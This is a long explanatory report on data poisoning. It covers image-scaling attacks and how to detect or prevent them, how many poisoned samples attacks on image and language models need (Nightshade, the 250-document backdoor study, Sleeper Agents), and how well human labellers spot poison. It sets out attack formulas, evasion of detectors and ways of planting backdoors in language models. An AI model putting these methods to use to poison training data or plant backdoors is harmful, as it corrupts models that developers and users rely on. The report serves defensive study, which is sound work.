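S is the base image, which the reviewer is supposed to see, and Δ is the change to it. H is the hidden image, already at the network's input size. The first expression is the sum of the squared pixel changes. The condition requires each pixel of the shrunken picture to differ from the matching pixel of H by no more than ε, for example 1 on the scale from 0 to 255. The altered pixels must also stay within that scale.

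The formula combines two goals. The shrunken picture has to match the hidden image, and the full-size picture has to look like the base image. Either goal is easy to meet alone. For example, an attacker who didn't care how the full-size picture looked could submit the hidden image itself.

Standard software can solve the problem because each pixel of the small picture is a weighted sum of pixels in the large one, and the weights don't depend on what the picture shows. Common libraries shrink a picture first horizontally and then vertically. The attacker's program works through these two steps in reverse order and can treat each row or column separately.

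The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the network's input size, but nothing else about the model or its training data. Feature collision, by contrast, often fails when the victim uses a different network from the one the attacker used to make the poison. Only a few algorithms and input sizes are common, and an attacker can find the right combination by sending test pictures to a finished system. Xiao and colleagues fooled cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent without knowing how those services resized images. Their attacks made finished models misclassify pictures but didn't poison any training data.

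The attack is less reliable against a public dataset, because the dataset's users may train at different image sizes. Suppose an attacker prepares an 896-pixel image for a 224-pixel network, but a user trains a 299-pixel network. Nearest-neighbour scaling then samples roughly every third pixel in each direction, while the attacker has altered every fourth. Only about 1 in 16 of the sampled pixels are altered, so the resized image shows the base image with some specks. The attacker therefore has to choose one popular setting, and the poison will fail for users with other settings.

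### Why some resizing software is vulnerable

Quiring and colleagues traced the weakness to two numbers. A scaling algorithm moves a small window, called a kernel, across the picture and calculates one new pixel at each stop. The kernel width σ is the number of pixels the window covers in each direction. The scaling ratio β is the distance between stops. When the distance is greater than the width, the window skips the pixels in between. For a square picture, the share r of pixels that can affect the result is

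r ≤ (σ/β)²

With β = 4, this gives a share of 1/16 for a kernel one pixel wide and 1/4 for a kernel two pixels wide. The attacker can raise β by choosing a larger base image. With β = 8, the shares fall to 1/64 and 1/16.

In signal processing, this is a case of aliasing, in which samples taken too far apart suggest a pattern that isn't there. Aliasing also makes wheels in films seem to turn backwards. Normally it happens by accident, but here the attacker adds a fine pattern that repeats at exactly the distance between the samples.

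The remedy is a kernel that widens as the ratio grows. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV 4.1, the image functions of TensorFlow 1.14, and Pillow 6.0 to find out which ones use such a kernel. The table shows the kernel widths they found. Bicubic and Lanczos scaling are similar to bilinear scaling but smoother.

| Algorithm | OpenCV | TensorFlow | Pillow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
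| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2β |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4β |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6β |
| Area | β | β | β |

When Pillow shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, its bilinear kernel is eight pixels wide, so it reads every original pixel, and the areas it reads for neighbouring output pixels overlap. An attacker who changes an original pixel to control one output pixel therefore also alters the output pixels next to it.

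The formula gives only an upper limit, and some software reads fewer pixels. A bilinear kernel gives a pixel less weight the further it is from the centre, and none at a distance of one pixel. If the centre falls exactly on a pixel, only that pixel counts, and bilinear scaling gives the same result as nearest-neighbour scaling. In the TensorFlow version that Quiring and colleagues examined, this happens at every whole-number ratio, while in OpenCV it happens only at odd ones. For the picture shrunk from 896 to 224 pixels, OpenCV's bilinear scaling therefore reads a quarter of the pixels and TensorFlow's reads 1 in 16.

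Quiring and colleagues then attacked VGG19 with ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if the network's five most likely answers for the shrunken picture included at least one of its five most likely answers for the hidden image. The attack succeeded with every algorithm except Pillow's bilinear scaling, where the success rate was 87%. But with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling, the attacker had to change so many pixels that volunteers always noticed the hidden image. Volunteers missed most attack images for OpenCV and TensorFlow at scaling ratios above 5.

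### Hiding poison in the training set

Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, used the method to hide two kinds of poison. They enlarged the 32×32 images of CIFAR-10 to 256×256 so that the software could shrink them. They trained the network on 40,000 of these images and used another 10,000 for validation.

These conditions suited the attacker well. Because the ratio was a whole number, 8, TensorFlow's bilinear scaling read only 1 pixel in 64. For a network with a 224-pixel input, a base image would need to be 1,792 pixels wide to give the same ratio.

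The first attack was a BadNets-style backdoor. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner, and the poisoned images had false labels. Quiring and Rieck ran the attack for each of the ten classes and averaged the results. With 5% of the training data poisoned, it succeeded almost every time, and accuracy on clean images barely changed. It worked just as well when they used image scaling to hide the square in the test images, or in both the test and training images.

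Hiding the square in the training images would suit an attacker who plans to use a physical trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. The camera would capture the sticker along with the sign, so the attacker would not need to manipulate the test image. But the scaling attack hides only the square, so a reviewer could still notice the false label. The poison rate is also high, which Quiring and Rieck attribute to their simple, unoptimised trigger.

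The second attack uses correctly labelled images. Quiring and Rieck took the faint overlay of the target image from *Poison Frogs* and hid it so that it appears only after resizing. A reviewer sees a clean photograph of a cat, labelled "cat", while the network trains on a cat with a dog showing through at 30% opacity. They tested 50 random pairs of classes, with one random target image for each pair, and varied the number of poisoned images. The attack succeeded more often with more poisoned images, much as Shafahi and colleagues had found, and hiding the overlay lowered the success rate only slightly.

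Quiring and Rieck describe the overlay in this test but not the feature collision, without which the original attack had failed. Either they used the step but didn't describe it, or the overlay was enough by itself in their set-up. Which of these is true affects how strong the attack is, but not whether image scaling can hide it.

#### Why a faint overlay hides better than a patch

To hide a black square in a light corner of an image, the attacker has to change isolated pixels from a brightness of, say, 200 to 0, and the resulting black dots look like a patch of noise. An overlay at 30% opacity moves each altered pixel only 30% of the way towards the target image. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the base image and 100 in the target, it changes by 30. The altered pixels are also spread evenly over the whole picture, so no area stands out.

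Quiring and Rieck thought a quick check would probably miss the noise around the black square, though a closer look could reveal it. They couldn't see the hidden overlay even on close inspection.

### A test on traffic signs

*The Image Scaling Attack and Unveiling its Risks in Traffic Sign Classification* (Reif, 2024) repeated and extended these experiments with German traffic signs in 43 classes. Reif enlarged the pictures to 800×800 pixels, then shrank them to 64×64 with Pillow's nearest-neighbour scaling. This ratio of 12.5 helps the attacker even more, since the software reads only 1 pixel in 156. Reif considers it large enough to hide the changes as long as nobody displays the picture at too large a size. The training set contained 108,828 images, including rotated, cropped and otherwise varied copies. A network trained on the unpoisoned set classified 97.1% of clean test images correctly.

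In the first experiment, the trigger was a yellow rectangle or ellipse that varied in size, shade and position, and the false label was the 100 km/h speed limit. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the network assigned that label to 99.0% of test images with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was still 97.1%.

The second experiment used correct labels. Reif hid a green rectangle in some images of the target class and didn't change the other classes. The poison rates in her results must be shares of the target class, since one class out of 43 couldn't make up half of the training set.

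| Share of the target class poisoned | Attack success rate | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.9% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 79.3% | 96.5% |
| 30% | 93.5% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 97.0% |

If the target class was again the 100 km/h sign, which makes up 3.3% of the training images, 10% of the class is only 0.33% of the training set. The 79.3% is surprisingly high, since the same simple approach had hardly worked for Turner and colleagues on CIFAR-10. Reif's rectangle always had the same size, shade and position, which may have made it unusually easy to learn. Traffic signs are also a different task, so her result doesn't overturn the earlier one.

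In a third experiment, Reif altered every picture of a priority-road sign so that it shrank to a picture from another class, and altered that class's pictures to shrink to priority-road signs. The labels matched what a reviewer would see, but the trained network confused the two classes in more than 98% of cases. This attack would be hard to use in practice because the attacker has to control every image of both classes. Any ordinary test of the model would also reveal the problem, since accuracy on clean images fell to 84.9% and almost every sign in those two classes was misclassified.

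In *The Image Scaling Attack*, Reif, Stolz and colleagues also replaced the digital trigger with a physical object at test time, to show that a trigger hidden in training data can train a model to respond to a real sticker.

### Detecting altered images

Xiao and colleagues proposed two tests for altered images. Both shrink a picture, enlarge it back to its original size and compare the result with the original. An unaltered picture loses some detail but still looks similar, while an altered one turns into an enlarged copy of the hidden image.

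The histogram test counts how many pixels have each of the 256 levels of brightness and compares the counts before and after resizing. The colour-scattering test calculates the average distance from the centre of the picture for the pixels at each level, so it can detect when the same shades have moved.

Quiring and Rieck ran both tests on their poisoned images, with the threshold set so that 1% of clean images raised a false alarm. The histogram test caught 94.5% of the images with a hidden overlay, and colour scattering caught 48.2%. Shrinking and enlarging an image with a hidden black square leaves the rest of the picture almost unchanged, so neither test could reliably find the square, even though it is easier for a person to see than the overlay.

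Even the better result would leave reviewers of a large dataset with a lot of images to check. If 500 images in a million were poisoned, the histogram test would flag about 470 of them, along with roughly 10,000 clean ones. An attacker who knew about the tests could also lower the detection rate considerably while making the attack only slightly less successful.

#### Looking for a regular pattern

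Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, looked instead for the regular spacing of the altered pixels. The Fourier transform describes a picture as a sum of waves and measures the strength of each. Pixels that differ from their neighbours at every fourth position produce a strong wave that repeats every four pixels. Across a picture 896 pixels wide, that wave repeats 224 times, which is also the width of the small picture in pixels. The defender therefore needs to check only that wave and its multiples.

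Earlier researchers had counted strong waves of any kind, which didn't work because ordinary pictures contain them too. A car's radiator grille, for example, triggered a false alarm. The 2023 study proposed two better tests. The peak-distance test measures how close the strongest waves are to the expected positions. The peak-spectrum test measures how much the waves at those positions stand out from the rest.

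Other tests use neighbouring pixels to repair the ones an attacker would have altered, then compare the picture before and after the repair. One version compares whole pictures, and another compares small areas separately.

The researchers attacked seven combinations of library and algorithm. For each, they used 585 altered ImageNet photographs and the same number of clean ones. They set the thresholds with half the images and used the other half for the results below. The table shows the average share of images that each test classified correctly.

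| Test | Whole picture replaced | Overlay at 30% opacity | Black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Repair, whole picture | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Histogram | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Repair, small areas | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Colour scattering | 55.9% | 60% or less | 51.6% |

Half of the images were clean, so a test that never raised an alarm would still be 50% accurate. This makes the figures for the black square look better than they are. The paper reports a 90% detection rate for the peak-spectrum test, but an accuracy of 89.8% with a false positive rate of 1.1% means that the test caught about 81% of the attacked images. With a multicoloured square, its accuracy was 78.8%, so it probably caught about six in ten.

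Combining tests hardly improved these results. Peak spectrum and the comparison of small areas together caught 86% of the images with a black square, at a false positive rate of 2%. Peak spectrum alone would have caught about 85% at a similar false positive rate.

An attacker who knows about the tests can evade those that look for waves. When the researchers tried this with the black square, the accuracy of the peak-spectrum test fell from 87% to 49%, while the backdoor still worked in about 77% of cases. Evading the test had more drawbacks with whole pictures. The test's accuracy fell to 63%, but the attack's success rate also fell, to 84%, and the pictures lost contrast.

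Quiring and colleagues argue that tests that compare pixels should be harder to evade when the whole picture changes. They base this on how enlarging works and on earlier tests of the repair method, but they didn't try new attacks on the pixel tests. For small patches, they think an attacker might also get past the comparison of small areas. The defender's tests are therefore least reliable against a small hidden trigger.

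The expected position of the waves depends on the size of the shrunken picture. A developer who trains a network knows that size, but the maintainer of a public dataset doesn't know what size each user will choose, so they would have to repeat the test for every common size.

### Preventing the attack

A developer can prevent the attack without finding the altered images by resizing every picture with an algorithm that reads all its pixels. To test this, Quiring and colleagues designed two new attacks on area scaling, one such algorithm. The shrunken picture always matched the hidden image, but the attacker had to overwrite so much of the base image that the hidden one became visible in every case. The attack designed to change as few pixels as possible still had to change around half of them in most pictures, and 28% in the best cases. Choosing the most suitable base image for each hidden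 image didn't help enough.

They also tried a new attack on Pillow's wide kernels. The attack changed a few pixels freely and the others only slightly. It never succeeded against bilinear scaling. Against bicubic scaling it succeeded once in 120 attempts, and that one success left obvious traces of the hidden image.

Robust scaling has drawbacks. Averaging every pixel takes longer than copying a few, and it can blur details that a network needs. Faint traces of the attack also remain in the small picture. In the tests, they weren't enough to produce the attacker's answer, but the network didn't always give the correct one.

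The second defence repairs the picture before shrinking it, so the developer can keep a vulnerable algorithm. The software finds the pixels the algorithm will read and replaces each with the median of the surrounding pixels that the algorithm won't read. At a ratio of 4 with nearest-neighbour scaling, each median comes from about 60 pixels. The median is the middle value when those pixels are sorted by brightness, so a few extreme ones can't move it far. An attacker typically has to change about half of those pixels to choose the result.

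This repair stopped every attack that had worked before. In at least 99.6% of cases, the network gave the same answer as for the base image. The repair changed the answer on about 1% of unaltered pictures. A faster version, which picks a random neighbour instead of the median, also stopped every attack but changed the answer on up to 11% of unaltered pictures. Both versions took far less time than the network needed to classify a picture.

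Quiring and colleagues then tested the repair against an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. The median version worked until the attacker could change about 40% of the pixels in each neighbourhood, and changing 20% already left clear traces of the hidden image.

This record is much better than that of most defences against poisoning, because resizing follows a short, fixed formula that researchers can analyse completely. But the repair protects only the developers who use it, and it doesn't reveal that someone has tampered with their data. A maintainer who wants to remove altered files before others download them still needs detection. Neither method is meant to stop the other clean-label attacks, whose changes don't depend on resizing.

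Reviewers could also look at the shrunken pictures, where a black square would be obvious but a faint overlay would be harder to spot at that size.

### Which software is exposed

The library versions in the kernel table date from around 2019. At that time, the popular frameworks Caffe, PyTorch and TensorFlow all used bilinear scaling by default. PyTorch relied on Pillow, so its users were fairly safe. Caffe relied on OpenCV, and TensorFlow used its own image functions, so both had the narrow kernel. Programs that called Pillow directly got nearest-neighbour scaling by default.

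Nearest-neighbour scaling is vulnerable in any version of any library, because it always copies single pixels. Reif's 2024 experiments used this method in Pillow. For bilinear and bicubic scaling, the risk depends on the library's version and settings. The 2023 detection study still treated these algorithms in OpenCV and TensorFlow as vulnerable, but neither its results nor those from 2020 can show whether the versions developers use in 2026 are safe. The successful attacks on cloud services date from 2019, and those companies may have since changed how they resize images.

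Developers can check their own software by changing one pixel of a large picture from black to white, shrinking both versions and comparing the results. If they repeat this for pixels in different places and most of the changes make no difference, the software is skipping pixels.

In August 2020, Konrad Rieck, who worked on both of that year's studies, said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had reported a real image-scaling attack.

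## How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Three poisoned image-caption pairs in a training set of three million can be enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture, and 250 poisoned documents among hundreds of billions of tokens can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. So few samples can work because almost nothing else in the training set concerns the picture or trigger that the attacker has chosen, so the clean data does little to counteract the poison.

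Suppose the trigger is a nonsense word that appears only in 250 poisoned documents, where gibberish always follows it. Adding a billion clean documents to the training data would lower the proportion that is poisoned, but would add no examples of the word followed by anything else. The clean documents could still weaken the backdoor indirectly, because the model might forget it between one poisoned document and the next, but only experiments can show how large this effect is.

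A common word such as "dog" is harder to attack because the poisoned samples have to outweigh thousands of correct captions. The number of poisoned samples needed should grow with the number of correct samples about dogs. The useful figure for a common word is therefore the poisoned share of the samples that mention it, whereas for a rare trigger it is the absolute number of poisoned samples. Papers often report the poison rate over the whole dataset, which measures neither of these.

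### Models trained on images and captions

In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked models of the same type as CLIP, which turn each image and each caption into a list of numbers. Training makes an image's list similar to that of its own caption and dissimilar to those of other captions. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's.

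For a targeted attack, Carlini and Terzis added copies of the target picture with captions about the false class. If the false class was "basketball", they could take captions containing that word from the training set. The captions had to vary because training can also remove a mismatch by changing the caption's list of numbers instead of the picture's. When one picture appears with many different captions, changing the picture's numbers is easier than changing those of every caption.

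The model chose the false answer out of 1,000 classes 40% of the time when three of the three million pairs in CC3M were poisoned. For a backdoor, Carlini and Terzis put a 16×16-pixel patch, less than 1% of the picture, on many different images and gave them all captions about one class. This attack needed about 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the dataset, to succeed 50% of the time. The backdoor presumably needs more samples because the model has to learn to respond to the patch on any picture, whereas in the targeted attack it only has to memorise one picture.

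Carlini and Terzis then varied the size of the dataset. Their main backdoor measurement had taken almost 10,000 hours of GPU time, so they switched to a faster one, the similarity the model assigns to two unrelated pictures when both carry the patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 pairs or three million. With 75, it stayed strong up to one million pairs and weakened at two and three million, so the size of the dataset does matter when the attacker has only just enough samples.

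The targeted attack is less consistent with the idea that an attack needs a constant number of poisoned samples regardless of dataset size. On YFCC, a dataset of 15 million pairs, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded only 20% of the time. The attack on CC3M, at the same poison rate, used a fifth as many samples and succeeded twice as often. Carlini and Terzis describe YFCC as not much harder to poison, and the difference in success may come from the kind of captions it contains.

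Larger models were easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with five million learned it sometimes, and one with 30 million learned it every time. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reviews later work, in which researchers optimised the trigger instead of using a fixed patch, and also attacked models that several parties train together.

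These experiments assume an attacker who supplies both the image and the caption, as someone who sets up a web page can, whereas someone who buys an expired domain controls only the image. The poisoned pairs also went into the training set without having to pass a filter like LAION's.

### How Nightshade attacks an image generator

Nightshade is a free program that artists can run on their pictures before publishing them, so that an image generator trained on them without permission learns something false. Shan, Ding and colleagues at the University of Chicago developed it to corrupt what a generator learns about a single word, so that it draws a cat, for example, when a user asks for a dog (*Nightshade*, 2023).

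Shan and colleagues first counted words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million image-caption pairs that developers often use to train image generators. The word "dog" appeared with about 0.1% of the images, and more than 92% of all nouns appeared with less than 0.04% each. An attacker who targets one concept therefore competes with only a small part of the data. In a first test, they gave cat pictures captions about dogs, and did the same for other pairs of concepts. With 1,000 such samples, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on three existing generators. However, software that compares pictures with captions finds most of these samples.

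Nightshade avoids the mismatch by starting with a real photograph of a dog and its real caption. The attacker asks a generator for "a photo of a cat" and then alters the dog photograph so that the generator's image network computes nearly the same features for it as for the cat:

minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0)

Here x is the dog photograph, δ is the change to it, a is the generated cat, and F gives the features. The size of the change, ‖δ‖, estimates how different the altered picture looks to a person, and the second term adds a penalty only when ‖δ‖ exceeds the limit p. This method applies the feature collision of *Poison Frogs* to generators.

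Nightshade samples are also more consistent than unpoisoned ones. Unpoisoned dog pictures and their captions vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out. Shan and colleagues choose captions that are strongly about dogs, and they choose cat images that are typical of the generator's output, so all the poison pushes the model in the same direction.

The Nightshade paper claims that fewer than 100 of its poisoned images can "completely control" what the generator SDXL draws for one word. Success rates were 70% to 80% with 50 images, and 85% on SDXL with 100. An attempt counted as a success if a classifier didn't recognise the requested concept in the output, so if the prompt asked for a dog, an unidentifiable animal counted as much as a cat. Without poison, the classifier failed to recognise the concept less than 8% of the time. When the attacker made 200 poisoned images with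 a different generator from the victim's, the success rate was still between 72% and 90%.

The figure of 100 poisoned samples applies to updating a generator that has already been trained. Shan and colleagues took SDXL, which had trained on more than 600 million images, and trained it further on 100,000 new ones plus the poisoned samples. If dogs were as common among the new images as in LAION-Aesthetic, only about 100 of them were unpoisoned pictures of dogs, roughly the same as the number of poisoned samples. Developers do update their models this way, so the test is fair, but a larger update would probably take more poisoned samples.

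A second experiment supports that. Shan and colleagues trained a smaller generator from scratch on a million pairs. As they added clean images related to the target word, the number of poisoned images they needed rose in proportion, staying at about 2% of the clean ones. If the same held for a generator trained from scratch on LAION-Aesthetic, which has roughly 600,000 dog pictures, an attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned ones.

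Shan and colleagues also report that attacks on 250 words, with 100 images each, damaged SDXL's output for words that nobody had attacked. The 25,000 poisoned images were mixed with 100,000 clean ones, so they made up a fifth of the images used to update the model. An attack on that scale would take a large, coordinated campaign by artists.

### Removing the hidden changes

Nightshade's effect depends on small changes to the pixels, which developers can try to remove. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which similar protections became weaker when developers adapted to them or upscaled the pictures before training.

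Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, built a tool to find and remove such changes. Because anyone can download Nightshade, they could produce as many altered pictures as they wanted and train a network on them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains how the network operates. It suppresses what the picture shows and reconstructs only the added pattern, δ̂. If the entropy of this pattern, a measure of how much information it contains, exceeds a threshold, the software flags the picture and subtracts the pattern:

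x_clean = x − δ̂

Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images, flagged no clean ones, and removed the poison effectively. If that detection rate held for images from the web, an attacker who needed 100 poisoned images in the training set would have to get about 500,000 scraped.

The tool is less reliable against some other protections. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that it failed to remove the changes made by Mist, a program meant to stop people from copying an artist's style. The same paper also tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, for cleaning protected pictures. In 87% to 100% of comparisons, human raters found that these pictures suited the concept better than those cleaned with LightShed or by upscaling with added noise, so a developer may not need a specialised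 tool.

Two years before LightShed, Shan and colleagues argued that any detector would have to work on millions or billions of images, and that even a perfect one would give artists what they want, because a developer who discards every Nightshade picture is no longer training on their work. The second argument works against detection but not removal, since a developer who can clean a picture doesn't need to discard it. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's developers, says on the project page that he wants to help artists get stronger protections. The team shares its code only on request and only for research.

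### Language models and the 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned or on the number of poisoned documents. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. The largest was trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They repeated each combination with three random starts and also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 72 models in all.

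The planted behaviour was to write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. A text whose tokens each had a probability of 1 in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50.

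With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 for every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would mean about 155,000 documents of the same length.

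Souly and colleagues trained a second backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poison rate between 0.1% and 5%, and again the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had trained on.

But this behaviour could take far more than 250 poisoned samples. In a test where every sample in a batch was poisoned, the model needed about four batches of 1,024 samples, partly because a model learns less from samples crowded into the same training step than from samples spread over many steps. Even so, the result of 250 is for one simple behaviour and can't be taken as a general rule.

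The number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, also mattered most in fine-tuning. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German at least 80% of the time, whether the full set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, moved the number from 20 to 90. The number of clean examples also made little difference when they planted a backdoor that made Meta's Llama 3.1 answer harmful requests. However, fine-tuning data often comes from contractors, so an outsider who can only publish web pages has no obvious way to poison it.

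#### Harmful behaviour and safety training

None of these experiments shows how many web documents it would take to make a finished chatbot answer harmful requests. A language model trained only on web text will continue a harmful passage with or without a trigger, so such a backdoor can be detected only after safety training has made the model refuse. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish and German because they could measure both before safety training.

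The researchers imitated safety training on the German backdoor, using German questions with English answers. In the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more cut its success rate to below 30%. In Pythia, 2,000 examples removed it almost completely. These examples trained directly against the planted behaviour. Ordinary safety training also trains directly against harmful answers, but there is no particular reason to expect it to correct gibberish after a nonsense word.

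That would fit earlier results that Souly and colleagues discuss. In *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), gibberish backdoors survived later training, while backdoors meant to unlock harmful answers mostly didn't. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found that backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models, but they had planted theirs during fine-tuning. The 250-document result is therefore good evidence that an attacker could make a model output gibberish in response to a trigger, but much weaker evidence about a chatbot that has had safety training.

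### Evidence from 2026

Graf and colleagues' experiments with comments that praised one company over another partly test whether the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated from the model's size and the poison rate. The table compares models trained on similar amounts of poison at very different rates. The shift is the increase, before fine-tuning, in how often the model preferred the attacker's company.

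| Parameters | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

A tenfold difference in poison rate hardly mattered when the number of poisoned tokens was about the same. In another comparison, however, about 600,000 poisoned tokens shifted a model with 150 million parameters by 16.0 points, while 520,000 shifted one with 1.3 billion by only 11.2. Model size changes along with the poison rate in all these comparisons, so they support Souly and colleagues' conclusion but don't isolate the cause.

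Graf and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite web text before training removes the kind of poison used in the gibberish backdoor. Against a developer who does this, an attacker would have to publish far more than 250 documents, if the attack worked at all.

People opposed to AI have begun to put deliberately bad text online. Zhang and colleagues traced the output of three tools that Reddit users discuss. Two trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages, and the third serves text and code with planted errors. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three addresses running such tools, more than twice the 250 that were enough in Souly and colleagues' experiment. But those 250 were enough because they paired one trigger with one consistent response, while these tools produce general nonsense and mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also found only one of the tools'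 pages in FineWeb, a training set filtered from Common Crawl.

### Which attacks keep picture and caption in agreement

Among the attacks on image-caption models and image generators, Nightshade keeps each picture consistent with its caption, while Carlini and Terzis's attacks put captions about one thing under pictures of another. Shan and colleagues tested the effect of this difference with an automatic filter that compared images with captions and was set to reject 10% of clean pairs. The filter caught 89% of the samples that paired a cat picture with a dog caption, but only 47% of the Nightshade samples. Removing the Nightshade samples it caught lowered the attack's success rate by less than four percentage points.

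The researchers also used software to replace all the captions with new ones. The new captions often still named the attacked concept because the pictures appear to show it, and the attack's success rate fell by less than six percentage points.

The clean-label attacks on classifiers also pass a label check, though on ImageNet the attacker had to supply about half the images in one class. The smallest poisoned shares reported for image models, such as three pairs in three million, come from attacks that use mismatched captions. A filter would probably catch most of those pairs unless the attacker swapped the picture after filtering.

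Web text used to train language models has no separate label to check. A person who opened one of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would see the gibberish at once, but a comment praising Citroën over Renault looks like any other opinion.

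## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Professional labellers who checked small photographs for poison caught about nine in ten of the images with false labels, but fewer than one in seven of those with correct labels and altered pixels. In *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested 48 labellers on 16 attacks to find out whether a developer can rely on people to pick out a clean reference set, a small set of samples known to be unpoisoned, which many automatic defences need. Researchers had often treated human inspection as the last safeguard. Zeng and colleagues point to a widely cited survey by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, which argued that a lack of human supervision makes poisoning possible.

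### The test with 48 labellers

Zeng and colleagues made 16 datasets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 100 images in each, using a different attack for each dataset. One attack changed only the labels, at random. Ten changed both the label and the image, including BadNets, blended noise, imitation reflections and a slight warping of the whole picture. The other five changed only the image: the label-consistent backdoor, the hidden-trigger backdoor and three versions of Narcissus, which the same group had developed.

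Three people from data-labelling companies checked each dataset. Nobody checked more than one, so practice on one attack couldn't influence the results for another. A web page showed them each image with its label, and they had to decide whether the image was clean and fitted the label. Zeng and colleagues measured two kinds of error:

false negative rate = poisoned images marked as clean / all poisoned images

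false positive rate = clean images flagged as poisoned / all clean images

The labellers missed 8.33% of the poisoned examples when only the labels were false, 10.8% when the attack changed both labels and images, and more than 86% when it changed only the images. They also flagged 9.13% of the clean images.

The first two results are so close that the labellers probably relied on the labels in both cases. Several of the ten attacks that changed both added a visible pattern. If the labellers had made much use of these patterns, they would probably have caught more poison than in the dataset where only the labels were false, but they caught slightly less.

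### What a flag is worth

Suppose one labeller checks 1,000 images, of which 100 are poisoned but correctly labelled. At the rates above, the labeller flags about 14 poisoned images and 0.0913 × 900 ≈ 82 clean ones. Of the 96 flagged images, 14, or about 15%, are poisoned. A random selection of 96 images would include about 10 poisoned ones. The table gives the same calculation for all three kinds of attack.

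| | False label only | False label and altered image | Altered image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned images flagged, out of 100 | 92 | 89 | 14 |
| Clean images flagged, out of 900 | 82 | 82 | 82 |
| Share of flagged images that are poisoned | 53% | 52% | 15% |
| Poison rate after removing flagged images | 1.0% | 1.3% | 9.5% |

In the last row, having people look for correctly labelled poison lowers the poison rate only from 10% to 9.5% and removes 82 good images.

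The value of a flag depends on how much more often people flag poisoned images than clean ones:

odds that a flagged image is poisoned = odds that any image is poisoned × (share of poisoned images flagged / share of clean images flagged)

The ratio in brackets is 91.67/9.13, or about 10, for false labels and about 1.5 for correctly labelled poison. Pure guessing would give a ratio of 1, so the labellers did slightly better than chance on correctly labelled poison, but not by enough to be useful.

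The images that pass the check wouldn't make a safe reference set for an automatic detector either. Zeng and colleagues found that a single poisoned image among 100 reference images reduced the share of poison one detector caught from 99.95% to 3.11%. If a developer picked 100 images at random from those the labellers had passed, nine or ten would be poisoned in the dataset where the poisoned images were correctly labelled. Even in the dataset where they were all falsely labelled, the chance that all 100 would be clean is about 36%.

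### The limits of the test

CIFAR-10 images measure 32×32 pixels and look blurry when enlarged enough to view comfortably, which may explain why the labellers flagged so many clean ones. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one dataset and say the effect of image resolution remains to be studied.

Few people reviewed each attack, too. The 91.67% for false labels corresponds to 275 correct answers out of 300, all from three labellers. Fifteen people checked the correctly labelled poison, and nine of them saw some version of Narcissus, so the average depends heavily on that attack. None of the five attacks was targeted poisoning, such as feature collision or gradient matching.

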